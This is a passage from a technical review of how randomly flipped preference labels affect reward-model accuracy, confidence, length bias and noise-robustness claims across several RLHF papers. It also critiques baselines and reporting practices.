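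Wu reports that DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% up to p = 30% and fell to chance at p = 50%. The second column below gives the exact drops. The third column assumes that the models scored exactly 50% at p = 50%, which would put DeBERTa's starting accuracy at 67.4%.

| Flip rate p | Drop in accuracy (points) | Above-chance accuracy lost | Drop predicted at 1.7 points per halving of effective data |
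|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% | 4.5 |
| 40% | not run | – | 7.9 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% | – |

The paper's abstract says that accuracy remains "virtually unchanged" while the average margin halves. That description is reasonable at p = 10%, where accuracy drops by 0.9 points, less than twice the standard error of a single accuracy measurement on this test set (about 0.5 points). It is still defensible at 16%, where DeBERTa's margin had halved and interpolation between the measured drops gives a loss of about 1.9 points, or 11% of above-chance accuracy. It is wrong at 30%, where accuracy falls from 67.4% to 62.9% and the model loses a quarter of what it gained from training. That drop sounds small mainly because the accuracy of reward models on HH-RLHF is so close to 50% to begin with.

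DeBERTa's drops in accuracy fall between those of the two simple learners from the previous section. At p = 30%, a learner that copies the most similar pair's label would have lost 60% of its above-chance accuracy, while one that takes a majority vote of 15 labels that agreed before flipping would have lost only 10%. DeBERTa therefore averaged out much of the noise, though much less than it could have if every pair had 15 clear-cut neighbours in HH-RLHF.

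The last column applies the data-loss rule from the previous section, under which accuracy falls by a fixed amount each time the effective number of pairs halves. With a constant of 1.7 points per halving, the rule matches the drops at 20% and 30% and slightly overestimates the drop at 10%. That constant is plausible, since Stiennon and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.1 points per doubling for a dataset of summaries, as quoted by Shen and colleagues. But because the single constant was chosen to fit these three points, the match only weakly confirms the theory.

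Wu didn't run p = 40%, so the experiment doesn't show where most of the 12.9-point fall in accuracy between 30% and 50% happens. The data-loss rule predicts a drop of 7.9 points at 40% and 11.3 at 45%, which would give a smooth curve that steepens. But a model whose accuracy stayed at 62% until p = 45% and then fell sharply would have produced the same five measurements. The rule must also fail close to 50%, since it predicts a loss of more than 17.4 points at 49%.

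Both studies include HH-RLHF at p = 30%, so their results can be compared directly. DeBERTa kept 93% of its starting accuracy, while the four models in the 2024 study kept between 78.9% and 92.7%. Every model lost accuracy, but the amount evidently depends on the model or the training settings.

### Two further sweeps

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes the missing result for a 40% flip rate, although for DPO instead of a separate reward model. Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on HH-RLHF had an accuracy of 63.3% without flips, then 62.3%, 62.9%, 58.5% and 57.0% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Accuracy was higher at 20% than at 10%, so random variation must be at least several tenths of a percentage point.

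The random-replacement experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* used replacement rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, which correspond to flip rates of about 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% and 50%. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs on HelpSteer2, a dataset with seven-level labels, using a single seed and their own loss, which fits these levels. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another benchmark with a chance level of 50%.

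The table converts all of these results to above-chance accuracy kept.

| Flip rate or its equivalent | DeBERTa, HH-RLHF | Pythia-2.8B with DPO, HH-RLHF | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 92% | – | – |
| 12.5% | – | – | 89% | 101% |
| 20% | 86% | 97% | – | – |
| 25% | – | – | 75% | 84% |
| 30% | 74% | 64% | – | – |
| 37.5% | – | – | 65% | 63% |
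| 40% | – | 53% | – | – |
| 50% | 0% | – | 9% | −31% |

The columns are surprisingly similar, considering how much the models, losses and test sets differ. Models keep around 90% or more of their above-chance accuracy at flip rates of 10–12.5%, roughly two thirds to three quarters at 30%, and a little over half at 40%. The DPO result at 40% is close to the 55% that the data-loss rule predicts for DeBERTa. These results fit the smooth curve better than a late, sudden collapse. They also imply that raising the flip rate from 40% to 50% removes about as much accuracy as raising it from zero to 40%.

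A model that has learned nothing should keep 0%, but the results at 50% vary by category. With every label replaced, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.8% in RewardBench's Reasoning category, 44.1% in Chat Hard, and 39.8% in RM-Bench's Safety category. A model trained on random labels doesn't score responses at random. It may, for example, give higher scores to shorter texts, which will raise its accuracy in a category where the better answers tend to be short. Such accidents can move a benchmark average by several points in either direction, so small differences between the columns mean little.

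Another experiment in the paper moved labels one level up or down, which changes the strength of a preference without reversing it. With 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels moved, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% when none were moved. RM-Bench accuracy also barely changed. Most of the harm from random replacement must therefore come from reversed preferences, and little from preferences with the wrong strength.

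### Confidence falls first

Shen and colleagues explain the slow decline in accuracy using the probabilities that reward models assign to the labelled winner. As the flip rate rises, these probabilities cluster more closely around 0.5 for every dataset and model size. Theory predicts this shrinkage, which leaves accuracy unchanged as long as each probability stays on the same side of 0.5.

How fast confidence collapses is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. In Llama 7B reward models tested on RewardBench, confidence collapsed faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other two datasets. But on each dataset's own evaluation set, Llama2-7B at p = 30% kept the largest share of its peak accuracy on LMSYS (94.6%) and the smallest on HH-RLHF (78.9%).

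Flipping labels can even seem to improve a reward model. Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. To compute it, researchers group predictions by predicted probability, compare each group's average probability with its share of correct predictions, and average the differences, weighted by group size.

If the labelled winner of each preference pair always comes first, every prediction above 0.5 is correct by definition and every one below 0.5 is wrong, so the comparison is meaningless. Shen and colleagues therefore enter every pair twice, once in each order. For UltraFeedback, with predictions on RewardBench, the error fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 at p = 30%.

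An ideal model's calibration error would rise with flipping. Without flips, its probabilities would match people's preferences and its error would be zero. With 30% of labels flipped, it would put a 90/10 pair at 66/34, making it underconfident by 24 points. The error fell by half instead, which suggests that the unflipped model was badly overconfident on the benchmark and that flipping happened to push its probabilities in the right direction. The researchers point out that a predictor that always gives the average label has no calibration error. A reward model trained at p = 50% is close to this, since it puts every pair near 0.5. A low calibration error after flipping therefore doesn't show that a reward model is good.

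Wu finds the same loss of confidence on HH-RLHF. Without flips, the margins of the test pairs have a clear peak above zero and a long tail to the right. As the flip rate rises, the distribution moves towards zero and becomes symmetric. DeBERTa ranked 39.0% of test pairs correctly with high confidence without flips and practically none at a flip rate of 50%, but confident mistakes did not become more common.

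Label noise makes predictions more uncertain, as Shen and colleagues conclude from results like these, but it also reverses some of them, contrary to their conclusion. Wu compared models trained on flipped labels with a baseline trained without flips, and found that they ranked the responses differently on 11.3% of test pairs at p = 10%, 20.4% at 30% and 43.7% at 50%. Combining these figures with the accuracy drops gives how many rankings improved and how many got worse.

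| Flip rate p | Ranking differs from the baseline | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 43.7% | 30.6% | 13.2% |

At p = 30%, one ranking in five is reversed, and almost two thirds as many reversals correct a ranking as make one wrong. Accuracy falls only by the difference between the two. Some of these reversals are unrelated to flipped labels, because two models trained on identical data with different seeds would also disagree on close calls. Even so, a developer who swapped one of these models for another would see far more individual rankings change than the drop in accuracy suggests.

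### Where the margin halves

To summarise the shrinkage in one number, Wu estimated the flip rate at which the average margin on test pairs falls to half of its value without flips. The estimate comes from fitting an S-shaped curve,

margin at p = m₀ / (1 + exp(k(p − p₅₀))),

where m₀ is the observed average margin without flips, k controls the steepness and p₅₀ is the halving point. Fitted separately for each seed, the halving point was 16.3% for DeBERTa, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and 32.6% for Gemma, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

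An ideal model's margin should have halved by p = 25% at the latest. This limit also applies to the average margin over many pairs, because it holds for each pair. Base noise doesn't change this limit, since the model trained without flips learned from the same base noise.

DeBERTa is within the limit. The ideal margin halves earlier than 25% when the clean margin is large, and a halving point of 16.3% corresponds to a clean margin of about 2.7, or 94% confidence. Few pairs in HH-RLHF deserve that much confidence, since the dataset's creators agreed with their annotators only about 63% of the time. But an average margin depends heavily on the pairs with the largest margins, and an overconfident model will have many of these. The result is consistent with the theory but does not test it precisely.

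Gemma exceeds the limit by 7.6 points. If the fitted curve is close to the data at p = 30%, the model kept more than half of its margin there, while an ideal model could have kept at most 40%. Wu suggests that the larger model is more robust because of its capacity, but capacity alone can't explain the result, because the limit already assumes unlimited capacity and data. The paper offers no other explanation, and what follows is conjecture.

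One possible explanation is the choice of curve. Gemma's halving point falls between flip rates of 30% and 50%, where there are no measurements, so its exact position depends on the assumed S shape. That shape is a poor match for the theory, which predicts that margins fall fastest at the start. But fitting the same curve to a straight decline, with the average margin at 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 0% of its starting value, gives a halving point of about 25%. The choice of curve therefore doesn't create an excess by itself, although it may exaggerate a real one. Random variation is also possible with only three seeds, though not very likely.

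Another possible explanation is short training. After one epoch at a low learning rate, Gemma's margins may still have been growing. With plain gradient descent, this wouldn't raise the halving point, because flipping also slows the growth of margins, by a factor of at least 1 − 2p. But most language models are trained with Adam-type optimisers, which rescale each update by the size of recent gradients. This might partly cancel the slowdown, leaving the margins at p = 30% closer to the unflipped ones than they would have been after longer training. Training Gemma for longer, or recording its margins throughout the epoch, would test this.

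Memorisation is a less likely explanation. The model was trained on each pair once, and any wrong labels it memorised would be as likely to lower the margin on an unrelated test pair as to raise it.

At the halving point, DeBERTa had lost only about a ninth of its above-chance accuracy, so this point doesn't mark the flip rate at which a reward model loses half its usefulness. In Wu's best-of-N test, the responses selected with a reward model trained at p = 50% were no better than responses picked at random, as scored by the reward model trained without flips.

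### Scores track length more closely

Longer responses tend to get higher scores from reward models, even without flips. Wu measured 13 surface features of the 17,104 test responses, including length, punctuation and the number of list items, and correlated them with the scores. The Pearson correlation between length in characters and score was 0.16 without flips, 0.22 at p = 10% and 20%, and 0.29 at 30%. The correlation with word count rose similarly, from 0.16 to 0.28.

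This makes sense if length is easy to learn. When flipped labels weaken the evidence, the model may still learn a simple pattern that runs through the whole dataset but miss subtler differences in quality. Reliance on length could also explain part of the slow fall in accuracy, since annotators prefer longer answers on some datasets. A model that relied increasingly on length would keep some of its accuracy on the test set but lose accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter.

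The paper's headline figure, an increase from 0.16 without flips to 0.39 at p = 50%, overstates the trend because it compares two different measures. The first number is a Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the scores, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation at 50% is 0.15, slightly lower than without flips, which Wu attributes to the scores being squeezed towards zero. The rise up to 30% is more reliable because it uses the same measure throughout.

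The 0.39 correlation with length is puzzling because, at p = 50%, the labels favour the longer response as often as the shorter one, apart from chance imbalances, so they can't teach the model to prefer length. Wu takes the result to mean that a model trained on pure noise orders responses by length. A more cautious reading is that length is a prominent feature in the base model, so an arbitrary scoring function built on that model will often correlate with length, positively or negatively. The sign would then depend on the seed. The analysis uses one score per test response, but it is unclear whether these scores come from one seed or an average of five. The positive correlation is consistent with another result. The models trained at p = 50% agreed with the baseline, which also favours longer responses, on 56% of test pairs, more than the 50% expected from unrelated scores.

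### Detecting flipped labels

A developer who received a dataset with 10% of its labels flipped would have little reason to suspect it from a held-out accuracy of 66.5% instead of 67.4%, particularly without knowing what accuracy to expect. Wu tried several statistical tests on the DeBERTa models to see whether they detect flipped labels better than accuracy does.

The most sensitive test is a permutation test that compares five models trained on flipped labels with five trained without flips. It measures how differently the two groups rank the test pairs, then randomly reassigns the models to the two groups 10,000 times to see how often chance produces a difference as large. This test detected every flip rate, including 10%, at the 1% significance level. It requires ten training runs and, more importantly, a version of the dataset known to be free of flips.

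To compare one model of each kind, Wu used McNemar's test, which uses only the test pairs that exactly one of the two models ranks correctly. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these pairs. At p = 10%, the models disagree on about 966 of the 8,552 pairs, and the baseline is right on about 77 more of them than the other model. Chance alone would produce a difference with a standard deviation of 31, so an average comparison is about 2.5 standard deviations from an even split, just past the usual threshold for significance. The test detected a difference in 64% of the 25 possible comparisons between seeds at p = 10%, and in all of them from p = 20% on.

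McNemar's test takes less compute than the permutation test, but it still needs a trusted reference model. A significant result shows that the two models differ in accuracy, but not that flipped labels are the cause. Different seeds or training settings can also produce a difference.

A third statistic can easily mislead, because it is good at detecting a change in margins but almost useless for judging the size of that change. Wu subtracted the flipped model's margin from the baseline's on every test pair, then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. The statistic was 0.36 at p = 10%, which Wu describes as a medium effect, 0.42 at 20%, 0.44 at 30% and 0.45 at 50%. It hardly grows after 10% because it ignores scale. If flipping only shrank all margins by the same factor, the statistic would be the same whether the model lost a tenth of its margin or nine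 tenths.

All of these tests compare a suspect model with a clean one. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* tries to do without the clean model by estimating the flip rate from the labels. The method fits the rewards on four fifths of the comparisons and freezes those rewards. It then uses the held-out comparisons to jointly estimate how strongly reward differences affect people's choices and how often a recorded choice is reversed.

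Random flips can in principle be distinguished from weak responses to reward differences because the two affect different pairs. Weak responses add disagreement mostly on pairs with similar rewards, while random flips also produce wrong labels on pairs with a very large difference in reward. The researchers check the method by reversing a known share of the labels (0%, 5%, 10% or 20%).

Such an estimate can't separate the experimenter's flips from base noise of the same kind. With 15% base noise, reversing another 10% should raise the estimated rate from 15% to 22%. This is useful to a developer, since the total noise is what affects the reward model. The method's weakness is that it assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong. If errors are concentrated on close calls, it may treat them as weak preferences and underestimate the rate. It also needs fitted rewards accurate enough to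 identify the pairs on which almost everyone would agree. That would be difficult on HH-RLHF, where the DeBERTa model trained without added flips ranks only about two thirds of test pairs correctly.

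## Noise tests in papers that propose new training methods

Researchers also flip labels to show that a new training method tolerates errors better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model does. For comparison, they train an ordinary reward model on the same flipped labels, and these baselines add points to the accuracy curve. The baseline results need more caution than the sweeps above because researchers have little reason to tune a baseline when a poor score makes their own method look better. They also often test only one or two flip rates, and some report the best score from any point in training, which can hide damage that comes later.

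A badly tuned baseline mainly distorts the comparison between methods. The drop in the baseline's own accuracy is more trustworthy if the researchers used the same settings with and without flipped labels.

### Two Gemma models with a quarter of the labels flipped

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports the most complete baseline numbers. An ordinary reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, with positive and negative weights. The Bayesian model first converts those features into 1,024 non-negative random factors, most of them close to zero for any one response, then sums them with non-negative weights. The researchers expect this sparsity to stop the model from relying on superficial features such as length.

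They trained Gemma-2B-it and its similarly sized successor, Gemma-2-2B-it, on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from a large mixed dataset called Unified-Feedback. Training lasted two epochs and used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. The table shows accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same dataset.

| Model and training pairs | Ordinary, no flips | Ordinary, p = 25% | Bayesian, no flips | Bayesian, p = 25% |
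|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 77.2% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2B, 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 77.0% | 74.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 77.4% |

With flipped labels, the ordinary models lost 2.1 to 3.3 points, or 8% to 15% of their above-chance accuracy, and the Bayesian models lost 1.4 to 2.6 points. The Bayesian models led by 2.2 to 5.4 points without flips and by 2.9 to 5.8 points with them. Flipping widened the gap by at most 0.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero when each score has a standard error of about half a point. On these pairs, the Bayesian model is a better reward model in general, but there is little sign that it tolerates wrong labels especially well.

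Even the Bayesian models' general lead may be partly due to tuning, since their learning rate was 0.00005 and the baselines' was 0.00001. The paper reports that its model passed 71.75% accuracy within a quarter of an epoch, while the baselines had difficulty reaching that level in one and a half epochs. The higher learning rate could account for some of that difference.

The Bayesian model's lead was larger on RewardBench. With 40,000 pairs and 25% flips, the Bayesian version of Gemma-2-2B scored 80.6% and the ordinary one 67.5%, a lead of 13.1 points compared with 4.0 without flips. More than half of the 13.1 points come from the Reasoning category, where the ordinary model's score fell from 75.0% to 53.0%. But in the same category, the ordinary Gemma-2B trained on 400,000 pairs rose from 65.3% to 71.9% after flipping. Wrong labels can't plausibly have improved its reasoning, so the score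 in a single category can evidently change by several points for reasons unrelated to label quality.

The researchers also tried flip rates from 10% to 40% on Gemma-2B with 40,000 pairs. They report that the Bayesian model performs about as well at a 40% flip rate as the ordinary model does at 10–20%. That would put its accuracy on the held-out pairs at around 67%, about 7 points below its score without flips. It would keep about 70% of its above-chance accuracy, which is a substantial loss but a good result for a 40% flip rate.

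### Simpler changes to the loss

The same experiment included three older modifications of the Bradley-Terry model, and some of them did as well as the new method.

One version adds a margin term to the loss, so the chosen response must outscore the rejected one by a certain amount before the loss becomes small. With 25% of labels flipped, this version lost at most 1.1 points on 40,000 pairs and at most 1.3 on 400,000. For Gemma-2-2B with 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.8%, slightly above the Bayesian model's 74.6%.

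The constant-sum condition for noise tolerance partly explains this. With the ordinary loss, the sum of the losses for a label and its opposite rises by 0.24 as the model's margin goes from 0 to 1. With a margin term of 1, it rises by 0.19, because the term moves training to a straighter part of the loss curve. The sum is therefore closer to constant, but the difference is probably too small to explain the whole effect.

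Label smoothing did not help. Gemma-2B lost 2.8 points with it on 40,000 pairs and 3.0 on 400,000, about the same as with the ordinary loss. This makes sense because label smoothing in its usual form mixes a small share of the loss for the opposite label into the loss for the recorded one, which gives exactly the average loss under a small flip rate. Label smoothing therefore shrinks margins as flipping does, and it can't undo flips already in the data.

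The third modification, GRM (Yang et al., 2024), trains the network to keep generating text while it learns to score responses, which should stop its internal features from drifting too far. With 40,000 pairs, GRM lost 0.4 points on Gemma-2B and 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B, less than the Bayesian model. With 400,000 pairs, its accuracy rose from 73.2% to 75.3% on Gemma-2B but fell from 78.9% to 75.2% on Gemma-2-2B.

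The same wrong labels appear to help one model by 2.1 points and hurt another of the same size by 3.7, which is hard to explain unless the runs vary a good deal or some of the figures are wrong. At least one set of the results without flips is probably a copying error, because all five RewardBench figures for this version of GRM with 400,000 pairs are identical to those for a different version with 40,000.

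### What a flipped pair was worth

The two dataset sizes allow a check on the theory that wasn't possible with Wu's sweep, where the accuracy gained per doubling of the data had to be fitted to the results. Here, the gain from more data can be measured directly from the ordinary models trained without flips. Ten times as many pairs raised their accuracy by 3.3 points for Gemma-2B and 2.1 points for Gemma-2-2B.

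When 25% of labels are flipped, each pair should in theory be worth 0.25 of a clean pair if people are almost evenly split between the two responses, and 0.11 if they split 90/10. Gemma-2-2B scored 74.5% when trained on 400,000 pairs with 25% flips, the same as with 40,000 clean pairs, so each noisy pair was worth about 0.10 of a clean one. Gemma-2B scored 69.5% on the same noisy data. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling of the data, that score corresponds to about 65,000 clean pairs, or 0.16 of a clean pair each.

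Both estimates are close to the theoretical range, and they suggest that flipping does more harm than the simple near-even figure implies. But they are rough, because an error of half a point in one score would change the Gemma-2B estimate by a factor of about 1.4 and the Gemma-2-2B estimate by a factor of about 1.7. Memorisation during the second epoch may also have contributed.

### A noise test with no clean run

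*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) also adds a margin term to the Bradley-Terry loss, but its margin varies from pair to pair. The margin is meant to be large when two responses are similar in meaning and the model gives them similar scores, and smaller when the model already separates them well. The method computes it by comparing all the chosen responses in a batch with all the rejected ones using optimal transport, a technique that matches two sets of points with the smallest total difference between them.

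Li and colleagues took 20,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset and added 20% label noise. They don't specify whether they flipped those labels or replaced them at random, which would reverse only 10% of all labels. They trained their reward models for two epochs with LoRA.

| Method, 20% noise | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 71.5% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
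| Fixed margin | 70.4% | 77.6% | 73.9% | 74.0% |
| Label smoothing | 70.6% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| APLOT | 71.8% | 81.8% | 74.9% | 76.2% |

HHH Alignment tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench consists of human judgments of answers by six language models.

These numbers can't be placed on the accuracy curve, because the paper has no run on the same 20,000 pairs without noise. The closest match is its main experiment, where the ordinary model scored 68.8%, 70.3% and 69.1% on the same three tests without added noise, about three points lower than with noise. This difference doesn't show the effect of noise, because the main experiment used Gemma-2B and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The noisy models may also have used a larger base model, since the paper works with both Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

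APLOT's average lead of 3.8 points over the ordinary model is also less reliable than it looks, because more than three quarters of it comes from HHH Alignment. All the scores on that test fit a set of 192 pairs almost exactly (72.92%, for example, is 140 out of 192), so the 8.9-point gain there is about 17 pairs. On Unified-Feedback, which has about a thousand test pairs, the lead is 0.3 points, well within random variation.

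Li and colleagues took their clean baselines from Yang and colleagues' GRM paper. The Bayesian paper gives the same figures, to the decimal, on every test for the ordinary Gemma-2B with 40,000 pairs, so these were probably copied too. If so, the clean and flipped scores for that model come from different research groups, and part of the 2.8-point drop could be due to differences in code or random seeds.

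### Peak scores and final scores

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward model that explains its scores. This language model reads a single response, writes criteria for judging it, assesses the response against each one and gives a final score. The researchers built it on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They trained it for one epoch on 17,817 pairs to imitate a larger language model's judgments, then for one epoch on another 20,853 pairs with reinforcement learning.

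During reinforcement learning, the model judges each response in a pair several times. A judgment earns a reward if it scores the chosen response above the rejected response's average score, or the rejected response below the chosen response's average score. The model can thus learn to score single responses from labels that only compare responses.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry baseline is not obviously weak here. Trained on the same data with no flipped labels, it scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench, with 86.3% against 84.3% at 8 billion parameters and 89.9% against 87.2% at 14 billion. PaTaRM scored higher on RM-Bench, by 8.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 9.4 points at 14 billion.

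Jian and colleagues retrained an ordinary reward model and PaTaRM with some preference labels flipped, then compared their peak accuracy on RewardBench. The ordinary model's peak fell steadily as the flip rate rose, and at 50% its accuracy was no better than chance. PaTaRM's peak was higher at 10% and 20% than without flips. They suggest that a little noise disrupts superficial patterns the model would otherwise exploit, forcing it to reason more carefully.

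That is possible, but random variation is a simpler explanation. A peak is the highest of many noisy measurements, so a checkpoint chosen by its benchmark score looks better than it is. Another experiment in the paper shows how much the choice of checkpoint matters. It also uses reinforcement learning, to train a language model that reads both responses and names the better one.

| Flip rate p | Start | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 96 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
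|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

At p = 20%, this model's peak score was at least as high as it was without flips. At step 64, it was 2.1 points behind the model trained without flips, and at step 160 it was 0.7 points ahead. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so the standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, and the final lead is not evidence that noise helps. Flipping 20% of the labels seems to have slowed learning without lowering the score the model eventually reached.

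The last row shows why peak scores can mislead. At p = 50%, the labels are uninformative, and by the last checkpoint the model had lost all of its above-chance accuracy. Its peak, however, is 81.4%, the score before any training on flipped labels. A researcher who reported the best checkpoint would conclude that the model kept 85% of its above-chance accuracy.

### Accuracy above chance at 50%

At p = 50%, PaTaRM's accuracy dropped at first and then recovered, while the ordinary reward model stayed at chance. No method can learn from labels when half of them are wrong, so the recovery doesn't show that PaTaRM did.

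Labels carry no information about preference at this flip rate, because the dataset would look the same if all true preferences were reversed. Any accuracy above chance must therefore come from the model's earlier training or from random variation in a single run.

PaTaRM started from a model that could already judge responses well. Qwen3-8B scored 78.1% on RewardBench before any reward training, and 78.3% after it was trained to imitate a larger model's judgments. The ordinary reward model starts from the same pretrained network, but its new output layer initially gives scores with no reliable connection to quality. It needs informative labels to learn which of the network's features predict human preferences.

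The 50% test measures how well a competent judge withstands training on random rewards. PaTaRM seems to have an advantage here, since the model that compares two responses directly had lost almost all its ability by step 32. Jian and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging over several judgments, which makes the training signal less erratic.

Their explanation accounts for the survival of old knowledge better than the recovery, because random rewards don't steer the model back towards the right ranking. One possible cause of the recovery is the training method's penalty for badly formatted judgments. This penalty doesn't depend on the preference labels, so a model whose output had become malformed could still learn to produce valid scores again.

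### Random replacement with seven-level labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports label-noise results for a new training method. The method learns thresholds that divide the possible margins into seven intervals, one for each level of preference, and trains the reward model to put each pair's margin in the right interval.

When a random draw replaces a label that isn't a tie, three of the seven possible outcomes reverse the preference and one turns it into a tie. The table shows the replacement rates converted using these proportions, with Llama-3.1-8B's average benchmark scores.

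| Labels replaced | Non-tied labels reversed | Non-tied labels turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The researchers write that performance at 25% "matches the clean baseline". This is true of RM-Bench, but on RewardBench accuracy fell by 3.9 points.

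Part of that fall may come from a difference in training length. The RewardBench scores in the row without noise are identical in every category to those in the paper's main experiment, where the models trained for eight epochs. The models trained on noisy labels ran for only five. If the row without noise reuses the earlier scores, the comparison combines the effects of noise and shorter training.

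Label noise reduces accuracy much more in some categories than in others. With half of the labels replaced, safety accuracy on RewardBench fell only from 89.7% to 87.8%, while accuracy in the Chat Hard category fell from 72.8% to 63.6%. The researchers suggest that preferences about safety are clearer and so less affected by noise. This agrees with the theory, in which noise does not easily overturn a majority of clear-cut labels.

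The experiment can't show that the new method tolerates noise better than the Bradley-Terry model, because the researchers trained no Bradley-Terry model on noisy labels. Three rival methods trained on clean labels scored 80.2%, 75.7% and 72.2% on RewardBench, almost exactly what the new method scored with 25%, 50% and 75% of its labels replaced. Taken at face value, switching to the worst rival lowers accuracy as much as replacing three quarters of the labels.

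Such comparisons more likely depend heavily on the particular training run. With Zephyr-7B as the base model, the rival method that had scored 72.2% reached 80.7%, and the new method reached only 76.8%. If changing the base model can reverse a 12-point gap, differences of a few points under noise are weak evidence that one method is better, unless the runs are repeated.

### The baselines on one scale

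The table shows how much of its above-chance accuracy each baseline from these papers kept. It leaves out the seven-level experiment, which has no noisy baseline.

| Baseline | Training pairs | Flip rate p | Kept on held-out pairs from the same dataset | Kept on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, Gemma-2B | 40,000 | 25% | 85% | 77% |
| Bradley-Terry, Gemma-2-2B | 40,000 | 25% | 87% | 68% |
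| Bradley-Terry, Gemma-2B | 400,000 | 25% | 88% | 95% |
| Bradley-Terry, Gemma-2-2B | 400,000 | 25% | 92% | 96% |
| Bradley-Terry, APLOT's noise test | 20,000 | 20% (type of noise unclear) | no clean run | no clean run |
| Bradley-Terry, PaTaRM's noise test | up to about 39,000 | 50% | – | about 0% |
| Language model comparing two responses | up to about 39,000 | 20% | – | 102% at the last checkpoint |
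| Language model comparing two responses | up to about 39,000 | 50% | – | 0% at the last checkpoint |

By interpolation, Wu's DeBERTa would have kept about 80% of its above-chance accuracy at p = 25%. All four Gemma baselines kept somewhat more than that on held-out pairs. They would probably have kept less if the experiments had made the Bradley-Terry model look more fragile than it is. It therefore seems reasonable to suspect that weak baselines exaggerate the gap between methods, but not that they exaggerate the effect of flipping on the baseline itself.

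The models trained on 400,000 pairs kept more of their accuracy than those trained on 40,000, especially on RewardBench. This fits the idea that flipping labels acts like a loss of data. The two RewardBench results for the smaller dataset are the least reliable in the table because scores in individual categories swing widely.

These papers add little about flip rates between 25% and 50%, where theory predicts that accuracy falls most steeply. Only the Bayesian paper trained ordinary models in that range, and it shows the results in a chart without exact accuracies.

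## Do larger reward models tolerate more flipped labels?

Experiments so far don't show whether larger reward models tolerate more flipped labels. Most stop at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and nearly all change something else along with model size. The answer matters because production reward models have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, according to Wu.

### Two opposite expectations

A large pretrained language model already represents much of what makes a response good, so it should need fewer labelled pairs to learn what people prefer. If flipping labels acts mainly like a loss of data, a model that needs less data should lose less accuracy. Shen and colleagues found some support for the premise that larger models need less data. On all four of their datasets, the 7B models gained less from each doubling of the training set than the smaller ones did.

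*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the HH-RLHF paper, reports that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both dataset size and model size. If doubling the data raises every model's accuracy by the same number of points, flips should also lower every model's accuracy by the same number of points, and the larger model would keep a greater share of its above-chance accuracy. For example, after a loss of 4.5 points, a model that starts at 65% keeps 70% of its above-chance accuracy, while one that starts at 72% keeps 80%.

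Larger reward models might instead tolerate fewer flipped labels. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger language models memorise their training text faster, even at the same learning rate, and generally memorise more of it before their predictions on new text get worse. A model that memorises texts easily might also memorise the wrong labels attached to them.

Work on image classifiers shows how a larger model could do worse with flipped labels. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough label noise, test loss eventually rises again as networks get wider, so a medium-sized network does best. They saw this with as little as 20% label noise. In the simplified network they analyse, the part of the error due to noise grows with width, and its scale depends on the ratio of noise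 to sample size, so more data weakens the effect. It is unclear how far these results carry over to reward models, which start from a pretrained language model and often train for a single epoch.

Both expectations could be right under different conditions. Memorisation should matter more with small datasets and repeated training passes over the data, while data efficiency should matter more with large datasets and a single pass.

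### Size in the four-dataset study

The 30% results of Shen and colleagues look like this when arranged by model:

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
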